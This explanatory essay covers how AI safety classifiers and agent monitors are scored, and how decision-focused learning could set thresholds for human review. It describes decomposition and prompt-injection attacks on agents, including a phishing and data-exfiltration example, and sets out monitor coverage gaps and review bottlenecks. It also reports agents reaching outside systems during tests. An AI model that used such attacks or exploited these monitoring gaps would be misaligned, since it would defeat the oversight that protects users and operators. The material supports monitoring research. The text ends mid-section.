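# Scoring AI safety classifiers by the review decisions they lead to

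## How are AI outputs chosen for human review, and how are the classifiers scored?

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely an AI output, or a record of an AI agent's actions, is to be harmful. AI companies use these classifiers because their systems produce far more text and code than people can read. Based on the score, the system lets most outputs through, blocks some, and sends a small number to a human reviewer.

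Researchers mostly train and compare safety classifiers by how often they label an output correctly. This measure doesn't account for the fact that a missed harm may be far worse than an unnecessary review, or that a review team can only read so many outputs in a day. Operations research, the study of how to make good decisions under limits such as staff, stock or time, addresses this sort of mismatch with decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor to minimise the losses from decisions based on its predictions. It is still an open question whether this method would beat an ordinary, well-built classifier at deciding which outputs a person should read. Answering it requires knowing how outputs reach reviewers today and what the usual scores measure.

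### The path of one output

Suppose a model has written a reply to a user, or an agent (a model that works in a loop, running commands and opening files as it goes) has finished a coding task. A classifier turns the text into a number. Many classifiers are themselves language models, and the number falls out of the way such models pick their next word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual recipe: ask the model whether the text is safe, take the raw scores z that it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and ignore every other word. Then

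p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)).

Other classifiers give numerical scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and it averages several ratings of the same step.

The operator also picks a threshold, the score above which an output goes to review. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also sends more harmless ones to the reviewers. The operator can set a second, higher threshold above which the system blocks the output without human review.

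Human review often happens after an output has taken effect, whereas blocking has to happen before. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how AI companies monitor agents doing internal work. AI monitors go through transcripts of actions the agents have already taken. Human reviewers then look at what the monitors flag, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. Their review can stop an agent from continuing and can prompt a fix, but it can't prevent the action that was flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes after that. OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours later.

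Some outputs never reach a reviewer because of failures that occur before any threshold is applied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges while the classifiers were off. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no flagged exchange could reach a reviewer.

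### Guard models and transcript monitors

Two sorts of safety classifier do this work, and they see very different amounts of text.

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 or the Chinese Qwen team's Qwen3Guard, reads a single prompt or a single reply. According to Liu and colleagues, most guard models first decide whether the text is safe or unsafe, and choose a category of harm from a fixed list only if it is unsafe. Guards of this general kind are placed between the public and the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers running on Claude's inputs among the safeguards on its generally released models.

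A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's run, which may include the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads all of these.

The extra context matters because some harm can't be recognised from any single message. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts around two kinds of attack that can cause such harm. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the agent reads something that contains a harmful instruction, such as an email, and obeys it as if the user had written it. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

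Transcripts also take much longer to read than chat replies, which is partly why human reviewers get through so few of them. From here on, "output" means either a transcript or a chat reply.

### How much of the flagged material people read

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives the clearest first-hand account. A supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second, smaller model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and a tool summarised the rest. One researcher then read the summaries and roughly 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic's April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview put the number of full transcripts at around 50 a week.

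Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's later publications, report about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people still read about 50. That is one in 2,000, compared with one in 500 in February. The comparison is rough because the February monitor covered less of the company's traffic and may have counted flags differently. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a flag rate of one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read about one in every one or two million.

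OpenAI's figures are superficially similar. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a trade-press account of the company's own disclosure, reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of coding runs over five months. It checks each run within 30 minutes of completion and assigns a category and a severity. No real conversation triggered the top severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the moderate alerts amount to between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs.

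The two companies' figures measure slightly different things, though. OpenAI's 1,000 is the number of alerts that seemed serious enough to pass on, about seven a day, and its staff might well have had time for more. Anthropic's 50 is closer to a review capacity, the number of outputs that reviewers can read in a given period. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as one, noting that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to clear at 50 a week. They concede that a company could probably review faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

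Real cases can be extremely rare. After finding that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, and for this kind of harm it is less than one in 100 million. This figure is not a guide to other settings, because broader kinds of harm will be more common and public chatbots attract people who are trying to cause trouble. But it helps show why classifier scores behave oddly in this field.

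### Two invented classifiers

The running example below uses invented numbers to compare the scores. An AI service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%.

A classifier's recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags at its threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags at that threshold. Classifier A has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, while classifier B has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A and B could be the same model, with a higher threshold for A than for B.

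Accuracy is the share of all outputs, harmful and harmless, that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
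| Harmful outputs flagged | 600 | 900 | 0 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | about 500 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Total flags | about 1,100 | 5,895 | 0 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.91% | 99.49% | 99.90% |
| Precision | 54.6% | 15.3% | none |
| F1 | 57.2% | 26.1% | 0% |

B is less accurate than a system that flags nothing. It catches 900 harmful outputs a day that such a system would miss, but it also raises 4,995 false alarms, and accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed harmful output as equal errors. A is more accurate than the system that flags nothing by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Whether B's 300 extra catches justify about 4,800 extra flags in total depends on how bad a miss is, how much a review costs, and whether reviewers have time to read 5,895 outputs a day.

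F1 puts the empty system last, but it still ranks A well above B, and that ranking depends on the base rate. Suppose a researcher tests the same two classifiers on a benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. Their recall and false-positive rates stay the same, but B now makes only 5 false alarms because there are so few harmless outputs. B's F1 rises to 94.5%, against 75.0% for A, and its accuracy is 94.8%, against 80.0%, so both measures now rank B above A. For accuracy, the ranking switches at a base rate of about 1.5%, above which B scores higher. A published table of F1 scores can therefore rank two classifiers in the opposite order from their F1 scores in use, even if nobody has made a mistake.

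This is why Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for measuring misuse detection, since misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it. They report recall at a fixed false-positive rate and the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In their tests, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injections, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections.

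AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible threshold, including ones no review team could use. If a classifier scores 0.1% of harmless outputs above every harmful one and all the others below every harmful one, its AUC is 0.999. In the running example, the 999 highest-scoring outputs of the day would still all be harmless.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids that problem if the rate is realistic. Pramod and colleagues allow false positives on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. In the running example, that allows 99,900 false alarms a day. The 10% limit is also 50 to 100 times the rate at which Anthropic's monitors flag anything at all. A monitor that does well at this limit may do badly at a much lower one, and its score at 10% doesn't show whether it will.

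### Calibration

All the measures so far depend on which side of a threshold a score falls, or on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their actual values. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the outputs scored 5% are harmful. Someone who wants to weigh the expected harm of an output against the cost of reviewing it needs scores that are accurate probabilities.

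Liu and colleagues checked nine guard models on twelve public datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts a model's N predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and correctness:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. The confidence here is confidence in whichever label the model chose, safe or unsafe, so it is a slightly different quantity from the probability of harm. The best average for prompts was 14.4%, from a model named WildGuard, and the best for replies was 11.4%, from MD-Judge. The researchers regard anything over 10% as poor. Most of the trouble was overconfidence, with the bulk of several models' predictions landing between 90% and 100%. On a set of prompts written to trick models into misbehaving, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration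 error of 34.9%. A guard can evidently sort prompts well and still attach nearly meaningless probabilities to them.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer guards may do better. A second difficulty, which better models don't remove, is that calibration depends on how common harmful outputs are. A classifier might be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the outputs are harmful, then be used in the running example, where one in a thousand is. If harmful outputs look the same in both settings, and so do harmless ones, an output with a score of 90% now has less than a 1% chance of being harmful, because the change multiplies its odds of 9 to 1 by 1/999.

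### What published evaluations report

Pramod and colleagues surveyed the field and found that guard-model papers report accuracy or F1 on single prompts and replies. Those are the two measures on which the comparison between A and B changed with the base rate. Research on agent monitors has moved towards reporting recall at a false-positive rate chosen with an audit budget in mind. Pramod and colleagues propose scoring timing as well, crediting a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. By that standard, every monitor they tested did poorly on decomposition attacks. Ordinary recall would have counted many of the early and late flags as successes.

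The AI companies mostly report recall on attacks that they or their partners constructed. In February, Anthropic reported that its supervising model had a recall of 91% on 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks, and 98% and 100% on two smaller sets from outside researchers. In April, it also reported that one of its monitors flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it monitored, and noted that lower is better. Real harm seems to be so rare that nearly all of those flags must be false alarms, so this figure approximates the false-positive rate. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had separately reported. It also admits, according to IT Brief UK, that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. GovAI criticizes the comparison with employees because they may notice only the obvious cases.

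GovAI's further objection seems more serious for human review. Anthropic's recall figures describe only the first stage of the pipeline. Later filters can discard a transcript that the first stage flagged, and in February Anthropic had not evaluated the filter that did so. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. With 10,000 flags a week and about 20 transcripts read, a supervisor could flag 91% of the attacks and the researcher might still read none of them.

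## What is decision-focused learning, and how does it differ from predict-then-optimise?

Decision-focused learning trains a model to make predictions that lead to good decisions. The older and still more common approach, predict-then-optimise, first trains the model for accuracy and then picks the best decision as if the predictions were true. Operations researchers developed decision-focused learning because they found that the most accurate predictions don't always lead to the cheapest decisions when companies plan delivery routes, order stock or choose investments.

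### The common problem

Someone has to choose a decision w from a feasible set S, which contains every decision that practical limits allow. For a delivery driver, S might be all the routes from the depot to a customer. Each route is a list w with a 1 for every road it uses and a 0 for every other road. The list c contains the unknown travel times of the roads, and the total time of a route is c·w, the sum of the times of the roads on it.

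The driver doesn't know c when choosing. What the driver has is a set of features x, such as the hour and the weather, and records of past features and travel times. A model turns x into predicted costs ĉ, and an optimisation program, or solver, finds

w*(ĉ) = the decision w in S with the smallest predicted cost ĉ·w.

Both approaches do this once the model is in use, and they differ only in how they train it. Predict-then-optimise trains the model to make ĉ as close to c as possible, usually by minimising the squared error, and doesn't use S until training is over. Decision-focused learning trains the model so that the decision w*(ĉ) has a low cost under the true c.

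Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave the field its usual measure of success, the decision loss:

decision loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

The first term is the actual cost of the chosen decision. The second is the cost of the best decision the driver could have made knowing c in advance. The loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero whenever the prediction leads to a best decision. When decisions tie, Elmachtoub and Grigas count the worst of them. Without such a rule, a model could predict zero for every cost, which would make all the decisions tie, and get a loss of zero because the best one was counted.

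### Two routes

Suppose there are only two routes, and their true times are 10 and 12 minutes. Two models make these predictions:

| Predicted times | Squared error | Route chosen | True time of that route | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 12 | 9 | second | 12 | 2 |
| 2 and 20 | 128 | first | 10 | 0 |

The model with the much smaller squared error leads to the wrong route. The other model predicts arrival times very badly, but it puts the routes in the right order. The choice depends only on that order, so multiplying both of its predictions by ten would not change it.

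Accuracy still matters because the size of the prediction error limits how large the decision loss can be, as Mo Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) shows (this is not the Liu of the guard-model study). Perfect predictions always give perfect decisions, but many wrong predictions do as well.

When costs add up as they do here, the expected cost of a decision depends only on the average of c for the given features. Squared error is smallest, on average, when the model predicts that average. With enough data and a model flexible enough to capture the true relationship, training for accuracy therefore also leads to the best decisions, which helps explain why predict-then-optimise often works.

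The two approaches give different results when the model is misspecified, meaning that no model in its family matches the true relationship. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 past trips, two routes and one feature. The true travel times follow curves, but the model is limited to a straight line for each route, and it switches routes where the lines cross. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong route for a range of feature values. Lines fitted to the decision loss are far from the data, but they cross where the best route changes, so the model picks the right route on all 20 trips.

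Predicting the average can also fail when the cost is not linear in the unknown quantity. Liu's example is a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. If a unit costs 4 to order and a missed sale costs 10, the shop should order enough to meet all demand 60% of the time, since (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of average demand is the wrong number to use here, but the shop can predict the 60th percentile instead. Liu notes that with several products there may be no single set of numbers that leads to the best order, in which case the shop needs the whole distribution of demand. Many decision-focused methods assume linear costs, and almost all assume that the decision-maker knows the full feasible set.

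### Why the decision loss is hard to train on

Most modern models learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss would change if each of the model's internal parameters moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers the loss. For the decision loss, with parameters ω, the calculation is a product of three factors:

d(loss)/dω = d(loss)/dw* × dw*/dĉ × dĉ/dω.

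The problem is the middle factor, how the decision changes with the prediction. If the prediction of 13 and 12 changes to 12.9 and 12, the decision is still the second route and the decision loss is still 2. The loss stays at 2 until the first prediction drops below 12, then jumps to 0. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent doesn't update the model.

Liu describes the same thing geometrically. The space of possible predictions divides into cones, one for each decision that could be best, and every prediction within a cone leads to the same decision. The two-route case has two cones, separated by the line where the predicted times are equal. The decision loss is constant within each cone and can jump at the border. For data collection, Liu concludes that past cases near a border are much more informative about the right decision than cases where the choice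 was never in doubt.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Many methods call the solver for every training example on every pass through the data. With 1,600 examples and 100 passes, that means solving 160,000 optimisation problems. This is easy when each problem is a choice between two routes, but may be prohibitive when each is a large scheduling problem.

### The SPO+ loss

The usual way around a zero gradient is a surrogate loss, a smoother function that the training program minimises in place of the decision loss. The best known is SPO+, from Elmachtoub and Grigas, named after the initials of their paper's title:

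SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

The last term, c·w*(c), is the true cost of the best decision, as in the decision loss. The middle term is twice the predicted cost of that same decision, so it grows when the model predicts a high cost for it. The first term is the maximum, over all decisions in S, of the true cost minus twice the predicted cost, so it grows when the model predicts far too low a cost for some decision.

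For the prediction of 13 and 12, c − 2ĉ is −16 for the first route and −12 for the second, so the first term is −12. The middle term is 26 and the last is 10, so the sum is −12 + 26 − 10 = 4. For the prediction of 2 and 20, the sum is 6 + 4 − 10 = 0.

For these two routes, SPO+ simplifies to max(0, 2 − 2g), where g is how many minutes slower the model predicts the second route to be. The true value of g is 2. SPO+ falls steadily as g rises and reaches zero at g = 1, so training has a slope to follow even while the decision is wrong. The slope continues after the decision becomes right, until the predicted gap reaches half the true one.

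Elmachtoub and Grigas derive SPO+ from the decision loss in three steps. First, they rewrite the decision loss as a search over all of S, with a multiplier that penalises decisions with a high cost under ĉ. With the best multiplier, this equals the decision loss. Second, they fix the multiplier at 2, which can only raise the loss. Third, they replace the lowest predicted cost of any decision with the predicted cost of w*(c), which can't be lower. In the example, the second step leaves the loss at 2, and the third replaces a 12 with a 13, counted twice, which raises the loss to 4. SPO+ is never below the decision loss, and it is convex in ĉ, so training a linear model can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

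SPO+ has corners where the slope is undefined, but training can use a subgradient, a valid slope at such a point:

2 × (w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)).

For predicted times of 13 and 12, 2ĉ − c is (16, 12), so the solver returns the second route and the subgradient is (2, −2). A subgradient descent step therefore lowers the predicted time of the first route and raises that of the second, which is the correct direction. Since w*(c) can be computed in advance, each step needs one solver call per example.

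A surrogate is consistent if minimising its average also minimises the average decision loss, given unlimited data and a model that can take any form. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ under four conditions on how the true costs vary for given features:

- The costs have a continuous distribution, with a density above zero everywhere.
- The distribution is symmetric about its mean.
- Exactly one decision is best under the mean costs.
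- The feasible set contains more than one decision.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that minimising the SPO+ loss leads to the best decision. In one counterexample, the choice is between doing nothing, option 1 and option 2. The costs of the two options are equally likely to be (−2, 1) or (0, −1), so option 1 is best, with an average cost of −1. But a prediction of (−0.25, −0.5), which selects option 2, minimises the average SPO+ loss. SPO+ also fails in another counterexample, where the distribution is continuous but lopsided. The distribution of harm from AI outputs is presumably very lopsided, since most outputs do none and a few might do a great deal, so the proof gives little direct reassurance that SPO+ would work for review decisions.

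Squared error is also consistent, and it does not need the symmetry condition. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge that the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer SPO+ over squared error. The case for SPO+ rests on experiments with misspecified models.

### Other ways to train

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary et al., 2023), the field's main survey, groups the gradient-based methods into four classes: those that differentiate the optimiser exactly, those that smooth it with an added term, those that smooth it with random noise, and those that use a surrogate loss such as SPO+. The boundaries between the classes are fairly loose. Newer methods are mostly designed to call the solver less often.

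**Differentiating through a smoothed optimiser.** Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, let the decision take fractional values during training and add a small penalty on the squared size of w. The best decision then shifts gradually as the predictions change. With a penalty weight of 1, the prediction of 13 and 12 gives a blend of 25% first route and 75% second, and lowering the 13 to 12.9 raises the first share to 27.5%. In larger problems, they find this rate of change by differentiating the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum. They remove the penalty when the model is in use. A larger penalty makes training smoother but moves the training problem further from the real one.

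**Perturbing the predictions.** Another way to smooth the decision is to add random noise to ĉ, solve the problem many times and average the answers. If the noise shifts the gap between the two routes by anything from −2 to 2 minutes with equal chance, the solver picks the first route 25% of the time when the predictions are 13 and 12, which gives the same blend as before. A related method solves the problem once with the predicted costs and once with slightly shifted costs, then uses the difference between the two decisions in place of the gradient. These methods don't need access to the solver's internals, which helps when it is a commercial program, but they still have to run it throughout training.

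**Ranking feasible solutions.** In *Decision-Focused Learning* (2022), which predates the survey of the same name, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues train a model to rank a pool of feasible decisions by true cost. In their example, a decision-maker may take either, both or neither of two items, whose true costs are 2 and −5. Predictions of (−1, 1) and (5, −11) have the same squared error, 45. The first leads to taking only the first item, for a decision loss of 7, while the second leads to the best decision, taking only the second item. A loss that compares the best decision with each of the others is 4 for the first prediction and 0 for the second. The pool starts with the best decisions for the training examples, and the program calls the solver only occasionally to add new ones. Calling it more often takes more computing time but can improve the pool.

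**Learning the loss.** Some researchers fit the loss function itself. Liu describes "locally optimised decision losses". For each training example, the method tries out predictions, records the decision loss of each, and fits a simple convex function to the results. The model then trains on the fitted function. A later version learns one rule that produces the loss function from an example's features, so what it learns from one example carries over to similar ones. Both versions need many solver calls, but these run before the main training and can run in parallel.

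**Solver-free losses.** Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, do away with the solver during training altogether. They start from two facts about the decision loss. Only the direction of ĉ affects the decision, and a wrong decision costs more when the true costs are larger. Their WISE loss builds in both:

WISE(ĉ, c) = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²,

where ‖c‖ is the length of the cost vector. This is squared error on the direction of the costs, with more weight on the examples where more is at stake. It is consistent without any symmetry condition, provided that the costs are bounded. On a route-finding problem it trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods that Wan and Liu compared it with. It made better decisions than they did when a linear model was nearly right, and similar ones when it was badly wrong. Another recent loss, LAVA,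 compares the best decision with its neighbours at the corners of the feasible set, and needs the solver only to find those best decisions beforehand.

WISE is arguably only partly decision-focused. Its formula leaves out the feasible set S, so the loss is the same whichever decisions are available, and it can't give extra weight to the errors that would change a particular choice. If WISE does as well as methods that use S, some of those methods' advantage over plain squared error may come from weighting examples by their stakes, which is much easier than using S.

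### Less accurate models, better decisions

The experiments by Wilder and colleagues are still the clearest demonstration that a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. They compared the same neural networks under both kinds of training on three tasks, and added a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained only for accuracy.

In the advertising task, the program chooses 10 of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, without being given which customers each channel reaches. In the film task, it chooses 10 of 100 films that together feature as many different actors as possible, and must predict the casts from viewers' ratings. In the matching task, it pairs up scientific papers and scores a point for each pair in which one paper cites the other. The results are averages over 30 random splits of the data. AUC is the ranking measure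 from the previous section, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Model and training | Customers reached | Squared error (advertising) | Actors covered | AUC (films) | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, decision-focused | 72.6 | 0.0087 | 29.8 | 0.593 | 2.50 |
| Two-layer network, decision-focused | 67.6 | 0.0171 | 26.3 | 0.577 | 6.15 |
| One-layer network, accuracy | 45.6 | 0.0005 | 8.4 | 0.389 | 2.99 |
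| Two-layer network, accuracy | 18.9 | 0.0005 | 22.8 | 0.674 | 3.49 |
| Random forest, accuracy | 72.4 | 0.0004 | 15.7 | 0.500 | 3.66 |
| Random choice | 18.9 | – | 16.2 | – | 2.45 |

In the advertising task, the one-layer network with decision-focused training had 17 times the squared error of the same network trained for accuracy, but it reached 59% more customers. The two-layer network trained for accuracy had a very small error but did no better than choosing channels at random. In the film task, the model with the best AUC ranked third on decision quality.

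Wilder and colleagues examined the one-layer networks to see why. Most channels reach almost nobody, so a model can achieve a low squared error by predicting values near zero nearly everywhere. The accuracy-trained network did roughly this and missed almost all of the real connections. The safety classifier that flags nothing gets its 99.90% accuracy in the same way. The decision-focused network's predictions were very different from the true values. Its totals for each channel were all at least 13, while most of the true totals were below 1. But its totals correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.94), so they were a good guide to which channels to pick.

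A decision-focused model can rank the options very well even if its scores are uncalibrated and have no meaning beyond that ranking. Someone who later wanted to use those scores for a different decision would have no reason to trust them.

Some of the accuracy-trained baselines seem to have been poor, which weakens the comparison. An AUC of 0.389 is worse than a coin toss, and one trained network did no better than random choice. The advertising task supports this reading, because the random forest had the lowest error of all there and practically tied with the best decision-focused network. Wilder and colleagues attribute this result to unusually informative features, which allow near-perfect predictions. Decision-focused training didn't always help. In the matching task, the one-layer network was about as bad as random choice under both kinds of training, and only the larger network benefited.

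### Benchmarks, and where predict-then-optimise held its own

For years, researchers tested each new method on different data, which made the methods hard to compare. Mandi and colleagues' survey set out to fix this with a public benchmark of eleven methods on seven problems:

- finding the shortest path across a grid of 40 roads
- choosing a portfolio of investments under a limit on risk
- finding a path across terrain maps from the game *Warcraft II*
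- scheduling jobs on machines at the lowest energy cost, using Irish electricity prices from 2011 to 2013
- choosing which half-hours of a day to book under a capacity limit, using the same price data
- matching scientific papers under rules about their fields of study
- picking the top fifth of 25, 50 or 100 items

The costs are linear in all seven. The predictor is also linear in five of them, and the survey explains that a linear predictor was chosen for the grid to test the methods when predictions can't be fully accurate. This is a sensible way to compare decision-focused methods with each other, but a less neutral way to compare them with predict-then-optimise, because a practitioner who cared about accuracy could often use a better model.

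The grid and portfolio problems come from Elmachtoub and Grigas, whose experiments show how much this matters. For the grid, they generated travel times from five features, using formulas that curved more as their degree rose from 1 (a straight line) to 8. They then fitted linear models with SPO+ and with least squares, ran 50 simulations for each setting and tested every model on 10,000 new cases. At degrees 1 and 2, the methods performed about equally, and least squares was slightly better when the data were noisy. They suggest that SPO+ may overfit small, noisy samples because it is a more intricate loss. From degree 4 upwards, SPO+ generally made the best decisions.

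A random forest, which can fit curves, usually did worst with 100 or 1,000 training examples. With 5,000, it did about as well as SPO+ at the higher degrees, so a more flexible model with enough data largely made up for the wrong training objective. The pattern was similar in the portfolio problem, although the curvature had to be greater before SPO+ had an advantage.

The survey also covers practical applications, one of which resembles the review of AI outputs. Port authorities have too few inspectors to check every ship, so a model predicts how many faults each ship has and an optimiser selects which ships to inspect. SPO+ was too slow at that scale, so the researchers trained the model on comparisons between pairs instead. In another application, a delivery company wanted routes that matched its drivers' preferences. Decision-focused learning showed no advantage over predict-then-optimise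 there, which the researchers blamed on having fewer than 200 examples. Teams that monitor AI agents for serious harm may have only a handful of confirmed cases.

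## What is the decision loss when each output is judged on its own?

Deciding what to do with a single AI output is much simpler than choosing a delivery route. Either a person reviews the output, or the system releases it unread. The decision loss therefore depends on only two values, the loss from a needless review and the loss from a missed harm. We assume for now that the operator knows both values and has enough reviewers for every output worth reviewing. The operator can then decide on each output separately, because no decision affects another.

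### When a review is worth its cost

Let r be the cost of one review and h the cost of releasing a harmful output. Let e be the probability that a reviewer who reads a harmful output catches it, and p the probability that the output is harmful. Releasing the output costs ph on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus p(1 − e)h on average for the harms that the reviewer misses. The review is therefore cheaper when

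r + p(1 − e)h < ph, which simplifies to p > r/(eh).

In terms of review value, the same rule is that a review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent, peh, exceeds its cost, r.

If a review adds 1 to the loss, a released harm adds 100 and reviewers catch everything, the threshold for review is a 1% chance of harm. An output with a 2% chance of being harmful should go to a reviewer even though it is almost certainly fine, because reviewing 100 such outputs adds 100 to the loss and prevents an expected loss of 200. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

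If a reviewer catches only half of the harmful outputs, the threshold rises to 2%, because each review prevents half as much harm. Treating e as a fixed number is a simplification, since tired reviewers catch less. When people review actions that have already taken effect, e is the share of the harm they can still prevent. If eh is less than r, the threshold is above 100% and no output is worth reviewing.

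### Two mistakes and their prices

If an output turns out to be harmless, the best decision in hindsight was to release it, which incurs no loss, so reviewing it has a decision loss of r. If the output turns out to be harmful, the best decision was to review it, provided that eh is greater than r.

| | Harmless output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of releasing | 0 | h |
| Average cost of reviewing | r | r + (1 − e)h |
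| Decision loss of the wrong choice | r | eh − r |

Machine learning researchers already knew the problem of minimising this loss as cost-sensitive classification, which means sorting examples into classes when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan's paper set out the theory 16 years before Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced their decision loss. It starts from a table of four costs like the one above. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of the two mistakes, which here is r/(r + eh − r), or r/(eh) again.

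Accuracy is the special case in which the two mistakes are equally bad, so that eh is 2r and the threshold is 50%. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove the equivalent result in their notation, where the decision loss counts errors when the only possible costs are −1 and +1. Someone who picks a classifier by accuracy therefore assumes, probably without meaning to, that catching a harmful output is worth two reviews.

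Elkan also shows that multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the best decision. Only one number matters, which for review is the ratio of eh to r. An operator can therefore say how many reviews would be worth doing to prevent one harm instead of putting a sum of money on it, though the number of reviews may still be very hard to give.

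The four costs need a common baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known German credit dataset whose cost table assigned 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so refusing a good customer and refusing a defaulter should have had the same cost. The same mistake with AI outputs would be to assign 1 to a needless review, 100 to a missed harm and 0 to a review that finds a harm. The threshold for review would then be 1/101 instead of 1/100, which hardly matters. But if a missed harm cost only 3 times as much as a review, the threshold would be 25% instead of 33%.

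*A new perspective on classification* (2022), a paper about allocating limited resources, places cost-sensitive classification between predict-then-optimise and decision-focused learning. It calls cost-sensitive classification "semidirect" because the training uses the costs of individual mistakes but leaves out the later step that allocates the resources. With unlimited reviewers, that step isn't needed, so cost-sensitive classification and decision-focused learning have the same objective.

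### What classifiers A and B cost

With r = 1, h = 100 and e = 1, the running example has these daily costs:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag nothing | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | 1,100 | 5,895 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of released harm | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Total cost | 41,100 | 15,895 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decision loss | 40,100 | 14,895 | 99,000 | 999,000 |

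The decision loss is 1,000 lower than the total cost in every column, because even perfect foresight would require 1,000 reviews. A is the most accurate, followed by the system that flags nothing and then B, but B has the lowest cost, less than half of A's.

B's advantage depends on eh and r, but it holds over a wide range of their values. Using B instead of A means about 4,800 more reviews a day and 300 more catches, or 16 reviews for each extra catch. B therefore has the lower decision loss whenever eh is more than about 16 times r. If A and B are the same model at two thresholds, about 6% of the outputs that only B flags are harmful, well above 1%, so the best threshold is probably lower than B's. The operator should keep lowering it until only 1% of the outputs added by the next small step would be harmful.

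### Why accurate probabilities are enough

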